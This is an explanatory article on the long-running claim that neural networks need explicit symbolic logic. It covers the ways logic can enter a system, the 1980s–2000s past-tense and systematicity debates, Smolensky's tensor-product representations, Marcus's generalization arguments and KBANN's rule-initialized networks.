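# Does deep learning need explicit logic? The claim and its record since the 1980s

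## The claim and the ways of adding logic

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They underlie today's chatbots and much other artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1980s, some researchers have argued that such networks, however large, will fall short of general intelligence until someone adds explicit symbolic or logical reasoning to them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic early version of this argument in 1988. Scientific American reports that Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, found a spike in academic interest in combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning that began around 2021 and showed no sign of slowing.

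### Networks, symbols and rules

A neural network is made of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and turns the total into one output number. In the earliest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, inputs and outputs could only be 0 or 1, and the neuron in effect did logic. In *Neural=Symbolic*, a set of slides from IBM Research, Riegel (2021) shows how. A neuron that outputs 1 when p + q exceeds 1.5 computes "p and q", since both inputs must be 1 to pass the threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, it computes "p or q".

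Nobody can improve such a neuron by small steps, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and a slight change to a weight usually changes nothing. Later designers replaced the jump with a sloping function, and this made gradient training possible. The network produces an output for an example. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

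w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over a very large number of examples. Riegel points out that neurons lost their exact match with classical logic once they could output values such as 0.37 as well as 0 and 1.

A language model is a large network that has learned in this way to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

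A symbol is a discrete mark with a fixed identity, and an inference rule permits a step from some statements to another by their form alone. From "p" and "if p then q" one may conclude "q", whatever p and q are. Saker, Zhou and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, give the example square(x) → rectangle(x). Given the fact that a tile is square, a program with this rule will add that the tile is a rectangle. Symbolic AI applies rules that people have written, like this one, to discrete symbols. Anyone can open the program and find the rule, but in a trained network, information about squares is spread across many weights and simultaneous activations. Saker and colleagues observe that a person looking at these would not readily recognise what they represent.

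### Three claims in one

A popular version of the case for logic comes from Nicky Case's illustrated introduction to AI safety. In *"AI Safety for Fleshy Humans" an AI Safety explainer by Nicky Case*, habryka (2024) recommended it to readers of the forum LessWrong and expressed some liking for its "logic vs. intuition" frame. In this frame, early AI was good at step-by-step logic but could not recognise a cat, while deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, can recognise a cat but is poor at logic. It holds that uniting the two would bring the great advance, along with the great dangers.

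The scholarly version of the claim is more guarded. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with symbolic rules, programs or solvers, "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient. Their main reason is that reliable answers about objects in the world require a model of the world, which a symbolic component can supply. They also argue that purely neural systems need a great deal of data, struggle with structured reasoning, perform worse when conditions differ from those in training, and offer neither explanations nor guarantees. The last two complaints could be fair without being evidence that networks will stall, since a system that lacks both might still be very capable.

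Sceptics reply that people have said "just add explicit reasoning" for as long as deep learning has existed, and that the prediction has hardly ever come true. They object to the remedy, not to the claim that networks have been worse at the things humans do with logic. They say that when developers get a network to reason more explicitly, it is mostly by training it harder, putting more worked reasoning and computer code into its training data, or teaching it to use an external aid, and seldom by replacing part of the network with a human-readable algorithm.

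The two sides talk past each other partly because the claim has three parts, any of which can be true while another is false:

- Networks alone will stall short of general intelligence.
- Explicit logic is the thing they lack.
- People must write that logic in, because networks will not learn it.

Someone can believe that networks will stall without believing that they need logic. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and once a famous advocate of scale, had by late 2025 come to regard large language models as a dead end. His view supports the claim that at least one kind of network will stall, but not the case for hand-written rules. Someone can also believe that networks lacked explicit reasoning but have been acquiring it through training, which would mean that earlier critics were right about what was missing but wrong about how to supply it. Logic could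 also be useful even if networks never stall, because a calculator uses less computation than a very large network.

The sceptics' case is strongest against the claim that people must write the logic in, which is also the claim advocates commit to least. Belle and Marcus themselves leave open how much knowledge experts should provide and whether a system could learn its high-level concepts "partially or fully".

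### Six places where logic can enter

To add 145 and 372, a schoolchild starts from the right and adds 5 and 2 to get 7. The child then adds 4 and 7 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1. Finally, 1, 3 and the carried 1 make 5, so the answer is 517. This procedure, or something that does the same job, can enter a system containing a neural network in at least six places. For each place, it matters whether people wrote the procedure or the network learned it, and whether it is a legible algorithm, meaning one that a person can read and check.

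An engineer can build addition into the network's components. In binary, a column with two digits produces a carry exactly when both are 1, so the neuron with the threshold of 1.5 can compute the carry. The digit that stays in the column is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, which takes only a few more neurons to compute. Enough of these neurons chained together will add 10010001 (145) and 101110100 (372) to get 1000000101 (517) every time, for reasons anyone can check. This is the plainest sense of "adding logic", in which people write the procedure and can read it. A network's components can also come to perform addition through ordinary training, in which case nobody wrote the procedure and nobody can read it until someone analyzes the weights. The logical networks that Riegel describes mix the two approaches. Constraints make a neuron behave as a proper "and" whenever its inputs are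 clearly true or clearly false, while training decides how much each input counts.

A designer who prefers to leave the network's structure alone can change the training loss. Addition does not depend on order, so if f(a, b) is the network's answer to a + b, the loss can include a penalty for answering differently when the numbers change places:

L = L_examples + λ · (f(145, 372) − f(372, 145))²

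The number λ sets how much weight the rule gets relative to the examples. Riegel's slides contain a more general penalty. Each statement in the network has a lower and an upper bound on its truth, and the loss grows whenever the lower bound exceeds the upper, which amounts to a contradiction. In both cases people can read the rule, which they wrote, but not the procedure the network learned for getting its answers. The rule may also constrain the network less than it seems to. For example, a network that answered 0 to every sum would have an order penalty of zero. Belle and Marcus concede that a trained network may not obey the knowledge in its loss function, and that there is evidence that networks can learn unintended properties.

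Logic can also enter through the training data. A short conventional program can generate a million sums with their answers, or with the carrying written out, for the network to train on. Computer code and mathematical proofs that people wrote for their own purposes can add logic in the same way. The program that generates the sums is symbolic, hand-written and readable, but none of its code is in the trained network. The network has only what it learned from the examples, which may be the method taught in school, some other method, or a collection of memorized cases.

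In chain of thought, the logic is in the text that a language model writes. When a user asks for a sum, the model may write out the columns one by one before it gives the answer. The network can produce each small step at once, such as adding 4 and 7 to get 11, and the text records the carried 1 for use in the next column. The network learned to write these steps and a person can read them, but the text alone does not show whether they produced the answer or only accompany it. If they did produce it, step-by-step reasoning may be little more than quick recognition combined with written notes, which would make the contrast between logic and intuition much weaker.

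In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for our sum could come from a single line of code that returns 1 if the final answer equals 145 + 372 and 0 otherwise. People wrote that line, and it contains addition, but training uses only the resulting score, so the model has to learn its own method. People can read the line of code, but they can read the model's method only to the extent that the model writes it down accurately.

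The logic can also stay outside the network, in a separate program. For example, the model writes "145 + 372" in a form that a calculator accepts, and the software around the model runs the calculator and puts the answer, 517, back into the text. Belle and Marcus give two examples. In a system called Logic-LM, a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a symbolic program computes the answer. An extension that connected ChatGPT to the calculating service Wolfram Alpha could turn a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo into a lookup. People wrote the outside program and can read it, but the network learned to recognize that a question calls for a sum and to set the sum up, and nothing guarantees that it will do this correctly. If the model writes 154 instead of 145, the calculator will return 526.

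### Kautz's types, and what counts as symbolic

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a classification of the ways of adding logic to deep learning in a 2020 lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Saker and colleagues count five types in the lecture, while Riegel, who cites Kautz's talks of that year, lists six. Kautz's notation shows which part of a system contains or feeds another.

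| Kautz's type | Arrangement | Example | Place where logic enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out; everything between is neural | Standard deep learning | Training data or the model's text, if anywhere |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem solver calls on a network to recognise patterns | AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | Outside program, which is in charge |
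| Neuro → Symbolic | A network hands its output to a symbolic reasoner | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | Outside program |
| Neuro ∪ compile(Symbolic) | Training absorbs symbolic rules, which then vanish as rules | A network for symbolic mathematics | Training data |
| Neuro with Symbolic as a subscript (Riegel's list only) | Logical formulas shape the network or its training | Logic Tensor Networks | Components or training loss |
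| Neuro[Symbolic] | A neural engine contains symbolic reasoning | Disputed | Components |

The fit is loose, since neither reward nor the text a model writes for itself has a row. Kautz's types describe how the parts fit together, but two systems of the same type can differ in who wrote the procedure and whether anyone can read it. The types are also hard to apply. Saker and colleagues sorted 43 papers from five leading conferences and found the descriptions "somewhat ambiguous". They put 13 in the all-neural type at the top of the table and none in Neuro[Symbolic], which they considered a goal for future research, but Riegel places systems from 2014 and 2019 in Neuro[Symbolic]. Kautz's own recent work concerns outside programs. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes it as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists a 2025 paper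 of his, "Tools Are All You Need".

The top row of the table matters most for the dispute. If taking in and producing symbols is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then every language model is neurosymbolic, and the prediction that progress would need neurosymbolic systems could not have failed. Few advocates rely on that row, but they accept a much wider definition of "symbolic" than sceptics do. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church". They include language models that run code, and they find AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, "very much in the spirit" of the approach because its design draws on geometric constraints and prior knowledge of structure. In a footnote they ask whether adding an interpreter for the programming language Python is neurosymbolic in just the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false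 conditions can all hold together, but they do not pursue the question. This wide definition allowed Marcus to argue in the 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading companies had already proved him right.

Sceptics mean only a hand-written, readable algorithm that takes over work from the network. If a language model is given a calculator, the advocate sees a neurosymbolic system and the sceptic sees a neural network that has learned to use a calculator, even though they agree on every fact about the machine. So the verdict that "symbolic methods were needed" means little unless we also know where the logic entered and who or what wrote it.

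### What researchers said in 2025

The same looseness affects the best available figure for what AI researchers believe. AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the 475 respondents were from academia, and a fifth were students. Slightly over 55%, or roughly 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. One question concerned the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques required to reach human-level reasoning. Of the participants, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, and the other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. If these percentages refer to the people who answered the reasoning questions, as seems likely, the majority consists of about 160 people, or a third of all respondents.

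That result is still striking for 2025, well into the era of large language models, but it is hard to interpret. AAAI's report doesn't say what the percentage is a share of. It could be the components, the computation, the lines of code or the steps in an argument. When a language model passes 145 + 372 to a calculator, the symbolic part does all of the adding but only a tiny fraction of the computing. The report also doesn't define which techniques are symbolic, or say whether a technique still counts once a network has learned it from examples. A respondent thinking of chain of thought and another thinking of hand-written axioms could both have answered 50%.

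Another answer in the survey suggests that many respondents had the looser sense in mind. AAAI also asked which properties a process must have to be called reasoning. Only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver, and 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, while 72.5% chose the ability to provide explanations and 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge. One can consistently hold that a process counts as reasoning without a solver and that reaching the human level will require one. But the figures do not suggest that respondents wanted to bring back expert systems. The definition of reasoning remains unsettled, and *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) reports that two of the AI experts behind the report discussed it, among other topics, in a follow-up meeting.

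### How to score a prediction

The record of predictions might settle whether deep learning needs explicit logic, though opinion will not. Scoring a prediction requires knowing what someone predicted and when, whether the advance came, whether the system that achieved it included hand-written logic, and whether removing that logic loses the gain. Researchers call an experiment that tests this last point an ablation.

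Suppose a critic once predicted that no network would reliably add three-digit numbers unless people built the rules of addition into it. If networks still can't do it, the prediction stands, though that doesn't show that built-in rules would help. If a network learns to do it from examples alone, the prediction has failed, even if the examples included carefully written-out carrying. If the successful system has a calculator, the test is to remove the calculator. If the model still answers 517, and gets other such sums right, it didn't need the calculator. If it fails, the system needed hand-written logic, and the critic was right about that, though perhaps wrong about where the logic had to be, since the calculator is outside the network.

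Some predictions can't be tested this way. "Networks will never be generally intelligent" comes with no test or date, so nobody can show it is wrong. Ablations are also limited. They measure what a part contributes to one system at one time, and cannot rule out that a different or later network would work without it. A prediction that hand-written logic is necessary is therefore much easier to refute than to confirm. One success by a purely learned system would refute it, while any number of successes with hand-written logic would not show that the logic was necessary.

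## The argument that networks cannot represent structure, 1986–2001

Children learning English often say *went* at first, then *goed*, and later return to *went*. Many psychologists took *goed* as evidence that children learn a rule, since they were unlikely to have heard the word from adults. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that went through similar stages without being given a rule. They compared the network's behavior to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, though the wax contains no description of that shape. On this view, linguists' rules can describe speech well even if speakers' minds don't contain them. Critics of this view produced the classic arguments that networks cannot represent structure.

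### The past-tense network

A network takes in a fixed set of numbers, but a word is a string of sounds whose order matters. Rumelhart and McClelland dealt with this by cutting each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. *Came*, for example, becomes #ka, kam and am#, where # marks the edge of the word. They then replaced the sounds with phonetic features, so that kam counts as "stop consonant, vowel, nasal consonant", among other things. The network had 460 input units, each of which was on when the verb contained a particular triple of features, and 460 output units that represented the past tense in the same way. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, which gave 211,600 weights, all initially zero.

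Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and turned on with a probability that rose with the total:

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − θ)/T))

Here θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the outcome is. When a unit was off but should have been on, the training program added 1 to every weight leading to it from an active input and lowered its threshold by 1. When a unit was wrongly on, the program did the reverse. A separate decoding program, which was not trained, turned the output features back into a string of sounds.

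Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, showing it each verb ten times. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. For about the first twenty of these rounds, forms like *comed* were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why. It was trained on eighteen patterns, seventeen that followed a rule and one exception. The network got the exception nearly right when it was training on only two patterns, got it wrong when the other rule-following patterns were added, and got it right again after enough repetition, because by then almost the only errors left to correct were on the exception.

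Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen, 72 of them regular. It produced over 90% of their features correctly, but getting a whole word right is harder. They had the decoding program rate possible strings of sounds, and they counted any string rated above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as an answer. For 48 of the regular verbs, the only answer was the correct past tense. For another 12, there was both a correct answer and a wrong one. Another 6 had only wrong answers, and the last 6, including *jump* and *soak*, had none.

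The correct form was therefore among the answers for 60 of the 72 verbs, or 83%. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince scored the same results more strictly and counted 24 failures, or 33%. The stricter count is better for judging whether the network had acquired the rule, since an adult who has the rule does not waver between *kid* and *kidded* as the past tense of *kid*. Some errors were also unlike anything a person would say, such as *membled* for *mailed* and *toureder* for *toured*. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people were unlikely to make these errors, but noted that in an earlier experiment children gave the regular past tense of made-up verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that children in any case grow into adults who do not make these mistakes.

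### What the errors showed

Several of Pinker and Prince's objections concern choices that another designer could have made differently. The network represented each word as a set of three-sound sequences. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", which contain the same set of sequences, so the network could not have told them apart. It could also have learned to form the past tense by reversing a verb's sounds as easily as by leaving the verb unchanged, though no human language forms the past tense by reversal. Both are serious faults in a theory of language, but they come from the word coding that Rumelhart and McClelland designed by hand, not from learning by adjusting weights.

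The timing of the *goed* stage had a similar weakness. The proportion of regular verbs in training jumped from 20% to about 80% exactly when the errors began. Pinker and Prince examined records of children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no such jump. They also sketched a learner made of explicit rules, in which rival rules compete and each rule gains strength with every example. This learner would also pass through a stage of saying things like *speaked*. The stages were therefore poor evidence for either side, since both networks and rule systems could produce them.

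A deeper objection was that the network had no variable. The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" applies to any verb, because "stem" can stand for any verb. The network had only weights attached to particular features of sound. When a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that behaved differently, the network produced no clear answer. Pinker and Prince thought this explained why it gave no output for *jump* and *soak*. They argued that many of the network's faults could not be fixed, or could be fixed only by borrowing from the symbolic theory it was meant to replace.

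In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, which answered questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince (1988) denied ever having claimed that such networks could not in principle learn the past-tense rule. A later network that formed the past tense perfectly would therefore not refute them by itself, because one would also have to know whether it had acquired something that works as a variable.

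### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the argument general. It doesn't depend on the faults of any particular network, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic: whoever can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary".
2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts. The same symbols for Mary, John and loving occur in both thoughts, and the mind processes them according to how they are arranged.
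3. Nothing about neural networks guarantees such parts. An engineer could easily wire up a network that represents "Mary loves John" and cannot represent "John loves Mary".
4. So a network either lacks these parts and cannot explain thought, or has them and merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program.

The claim that thought is systematic is plausible for simple cases, since few people have met anyone who understands only one of the two sentences about Mary and John. It is less clear how far systematicity extends. Most people who understand "the cat the dog chased ran away" cannot follow "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which nests one more clause in the same way. Defenders of symbols attribute such failures to limited memory, and they may be right. But a network's failures could also come from limited memory or training, so a fair comparison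 has to allow such explanations for both people and networks, or for neither.

The explanation by parts is incomplete, because parts alone do not make a system systematic. A programmer can write a symbolic grammar that accepts "Mary" before the verb and "John" after it, but not the reverse. To rule out such a grammar, the explanation must also assume that the grammar treats all names alike. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa emphasized this point. If advocates of symbols may assume such a grammar, advocates of networks can ask to assume weights that produce the same behavior.

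Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that network architecture does not guarantee systematicity. It doesn't guarantee that a network can recognize a cat either, but training produces networks that can. They would reply that people don't become systematic by an accident of schooling, so a theory of the mind should show why systematicity is inevitable. That is a reasonable demand on a psychological theory. But for predicting what machines will be able to do, it is enough if training reliably produces systematicity, and no argument from architecture alone can show that it won't.

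The final step assumes that a network must either lack symbols or implement them. Pinker and Prince had drawn a similar contrast, but they allowed for a middle case, in which a network has meaningful parts that differ from those in any existing symbolic theory. They put the past-tense network in this category because its triples of features could be analyzed as an unorthodox theory of word sounds.

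The "merely implements" option later made the claim hard to refute. If a network learned from examples alone to handle every rearrangement of every sentence, a defender of the argument could answer that it must contain symbols after all. The network's success would then confirm the argument, just as its failure would. The argument still has content, since Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what explains human thought, and finding a symbol system inside a brain-like network would be a real answer. But the argument predicts very little about AI. An engineer who wants a machine that reasons has no reason to object if its network "merely" implements reasoning, and if training produced the implementation, nobody had to write the logic in. To make the claim testable, someone has to say beforehand what a symbolic part would look like in a network, so that others can search for it.

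### Smolensky's reply: structure in vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the most precise account of what such a part could be, which he set out in full in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1990. A network represents things as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If Mary is (1, 2) and John is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whether Mary loves John or John loves Mary, so it records who is involved but not who loves whom. Smolensky's solution was to use vectors for the roles as well as for the things that fill them. For example, the role of lover could be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6).

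To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result, written filler ⊗ role, is their tensor product. It is a small table of numbers, shown here with a semicolon between its rows:

Mary ⊗ lover = [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6]

John ⊗ loved = [2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6]

The representation of the whole thought is the sum of the two:

Mary loves John = [3, −1; 2, 1]

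Four units of a network can hold these four numbers as activity levels. Repeating the procedure with the names swapped gives [2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4], so the two thoughts now have different representations.

To find out who the lover is, one multiplies each row by the role vector and adds up. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The answer is (1, 2), which is Mary. Multiplying by the role of loved one gives (3, 1), which is John. This works because of how the role vectors relate to each other. Lover times lover is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so Mary comes through unchanged, while loved times lover is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so John vanishes. For any number of fillers f and roles r with these properties, the rule is:

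(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) · rₖ = fₖ

A network can also transform the thought without first taking it apart. Multiplying the table for "Mary loves John" by the fixed weights [0.96, 0.28; 0.28, −0.96] gives [2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4], which is "John loves Mary". These weights swap the two roles and leave the fillers unchanged, so they work for any other pair, including people whose vectors are new to the network. In this narrow setting, the weights serve the same function for the lover and the loved one as variables do in a rule.

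In this scheme, two-dimensional vectors allow only two perpendicular roles. The verb stays fixed in this example, but giving it a role would require a third dimension. If a designer uses more roles than there are dimensions, each answer comes back mixed with traces of the others. Thoughts inside thoughts, such as "Bill knows that Mary loves John", need larger tables, and each further level of nesting multiplies the number of units.

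Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a tensor product does not contain its parts as a written sentence does. A sentence about Mary contains the word "Mary", but the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1 do not contain Mary's vector, (1, 2). They argued that only the four activities exist in the network, so only those can cause anything, and Mary's vector cannot explain what the network does. This seems too strict, since the role-swapping weights treat the four numbers exactly as their hidden structure requires. Fodor and McLaughlin made a stronger point when they noted that nothing forces a network to represent thoughts like this. In the example above, a person chose every vector and every weight. Smolensky had shown that networks can represent structure, but he left open whether training would lead them to do so.

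### Why a network fails to copy odd numbers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had studied with Pinker, focused on training. His best-known example, which appeared in a 1998 article and again in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), uses a very simple rule, that the output is the same as the input. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers such as 1010, 0100 and 1110, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training numbers are even, so in binary they end in 0. The network is then tested on 1111. People who see the examples usually answer 1111, but a standard network tends to answer 1110.

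The cause lies in how training changes the weights. In the simplest case, the weight from input unit j to output unit i changes by

Δw = η · (target of i − output of i) · (activity of j)

where η is again the step size. The target of the last output unit is 0 in every training example, so training only ever pushes that unit toward 0. The last input unit is never active, so the activity term is 0 and the weights leading out of it never change. The other output units have meanwhile learned to copy their own digits, but the formula for the last unit contains nothing about them. An intermediate layer of units does not solve the problem. The output units then draw on shared intermediate results, but each still has its own weights for using them, and no example has ever pushed the last one to turn on.

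Pinker and Prince had noticed the same weakness in the past-tense network, which had to learn a large number of separate weights even to leave a stem unchanged. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) use the same function, f(x) = x, to argue that a system that has learned it should be exact for every value of x, which is easy to achieve with symbols. They also recall that the AI pioneer John McCarthy spoke of the "propositional fixation" of neural networks, meaning that networks represent statements about particular things and not rules with variables.

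The network's answer is still logically consistent with its training, because "copy all four digits" and "copy three digits, then write 0" fit the examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they bring to the task a bias toward treating every position alike. A designer can give a network this bias without writing in the copying rule, for instance by making all positions share one set of weights. Training on the first three digits then teaches the network what to do with the fourth. Alternatively, one input unit can represent the whole number, with activity equal to its value, and a single weight of 1 will copy any number.

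Marcus knew of such designs and did not claim that all networks must fail. He regarded the successful ones as implementing operations on variables. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's "merely implements" argument, but it is a better scientific claim because it predicts which designs will fail, and on which inputs. It is also narrower than the slogan that networks cannot learn rules.

### Infants and invented syllables

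In January 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported in *Science* that infants can recognize a pattern in syllables they have not heard before, a task much like the one the copying network had failed. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable strings that all followed either an ABA pattern, as in "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, as in "ga ti ti". They then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the experimenters measured how long they looked toward a flashing light on the side the sound came from. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was new, and the average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the new pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one.

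Two further experiments, each with 16 new infants, tested simpler explanations. One used syllables chosen so that the infants could not succeed by following sequences of phonetic features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants, and 15 of the 16 again looked longer at the new pattern. The other compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not distinguish them just by noticing a repetition. All 16 told them apart. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract rules with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first". The standard network for such tasks, which learns to predict the next syllable, failed for the same reason as the copying network. Its training had never pushed it to predict "wo".

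Network modelers answered within months. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and the network then carried the patterns over to new syllables. Michiro Negishi got a similar result by coding sounds on continuous scales instead of giving each feature a separate on-off unit. Marcus objected that Seidenberg and Elman's "same" or "different" training signal already came from a rule, and that Negishi's continuous units were effectively variables. McClelland and David Plaut argued that a network with no prior training is the wrong comparison, because infants have had seven months of experience with sounds.

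The objection to Seidenberg and Elman is fair, since they did supply the notion of sameness from outside. But the infants might also have learned what sameness is before the experiment, and the experiment cannot rule this out. The infant experiment is strong evidence that seven-month-olds apply a pattern to syllables they have not heard in it before. It doesn't show whether they were born with this ability, or whether a network with comparable experience would need it built in.

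### What each position predicted

Some of the predictions were about people. Pinker and his colleagues held that regular verbs depend on a rule and irregular ones on memory. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson drew three predictions from this theory: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply to all verbs regardless of their sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to harm the rule system separately. The network account implies the opposite on all three points. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had "won", though they were sure that the network models had turned language research toward statistical structure. Even a clear result would have settled only how people form the past tense, since a machine could do it well in some other way.

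Rumelhart and McClelland's position implies that a network trained on examples, with no built-in rule for the past tense, should eventually handle unfamiliar verbs as well as an adult does. It should reliably produce *jumped* and never produce *membled*. Ablations would count against this prediction if they showed that every network that succeeded needed a hand-written rule.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's position yields a prediction only if there is a way to test whether a network's representations have parts, and Smolensky's mathematics suggests one. If a trained network reliably distinguishes "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary", and does so for any names, researchers should be able to find a vector for Mary that stays the same in both roles, recover it from the network's activity, and change the network's answer by replacing it with another vector. This result would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's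 view of what systematic thought requires, and researchers have reported symbol-like mechanisms in some trained models. It would also count against the view that people must put such parts in by hand. A fully systematic network in which no reasonable test found such parts would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Marcus's prediction is the easiest to check. If some feature never varies in the training examples, a network with neither shared weights nor units that act as variables should fail on cases where that feature does vary, however many examples of the old kind it has seen. Later tests of compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, follow a similar plan, and Belle and Marcus still cite the 1998 article to support their complaint about unfamiliar conditions. Testers must know what the training data left out, which is simple when the data are a few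 binary numbers and much harder when they are a large part of the internet. If a network trained on both odd and even numbers copies 1111 correctly, that does not show that it could handle a digit that never varied in training.

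## Rules and logic built into networks, 1990–2021

While psychologists argued over whether networks could represent rules, some engineers built hand-written logic into networks or joined it directly to them. These systems were the most literal implementation of the claim. The engineers often compared them with networks that had no logic, and these comparisons are the closest thing to a test of the claim from this period.

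### Rules as starting weights

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where an enzyme attaches to begin copying the gene. By 1990 biologists had published patterns for recognizing promoters in the bacterium *E. coli*, but these patterns were useless as strict rules. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, describes a program called KBANN that turns such rules into a network and then trains the network on examples.

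KBANN gives each conclusion in the rules its own unit and links it to the units for its conditions. Each condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and each condition that must be false gets −4. If P conditions must be true, the unit's threshold is 4 × (P − ½). For the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E", the threshold is 10, and the activity of A is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − 10)))

When B, C and D are on and E is off, the total is 12 and A has an activity of 0.88. If B, C or D turns off, or E turns on, the total drops to 8 and the activity to 0.12. When any one of several conditions is enough, the threshold is only 2. If a conclusion can follow from either of two rules with several conditions each, KBANN first creates a separate unit for each rule. Otherwise, half the conditions of each rule could together turn the conclusion on.

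At this point the network only reproduces the rules. To let it learn more, KBANN adds inputs for features the rules don't use, links with a weight of zero between neighboring layers and, if the user wants them, extra hidden units. It then changes every weight by a tiny random amount and starts gradient training. Towell and Shavlik had to replace the usual squared-error loss because its gradient contains the factor a(1 − a), which is almost zero when a unit's activation a is near 0 or 1. In a network built from rules, activations are near 0 or 1 from the start, even when they are wrong.

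Their test data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The original rules rejected all 106. In the leave-one-out test, the researchers trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every sequence. The public entry for the data, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1987), lists the 1990 results. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients) made 8, a method from the biological literature made 12, and a program that learns decision trees made 19.

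Four sequences is a small difference, but KBANN's advantage was larger when there were fewer training examples. With few examples, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. With 80, the gap was about four points. Towell and Shavlik had 3,190 examples for a second problem, finding the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. With the largest training set, KBANN did two points worse than the ordinary network. They suggested that the rules for this problem were sparse, and also that rules may keep a network from finding a solution very different from the one its designers had in mind. With 1,000 examples, KBANN had fewer errors than the ordinary network on two of the three classes and more on the third, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)*.

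Towell and Shavlik also ran ablations on the promoter problem. A network with KBANN's connections but random weights did worse than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network. An ordinary network connected mainly to the DNA positions named in the rules gained only some of KBANN's advantage, so the content of the rules helped. Even quite inaccurate rules could be useful. KBANN still beat the ordinary network when one irrelevant condition was added for every two real ones, but did worse than it when 30% of the conditions were reversed.

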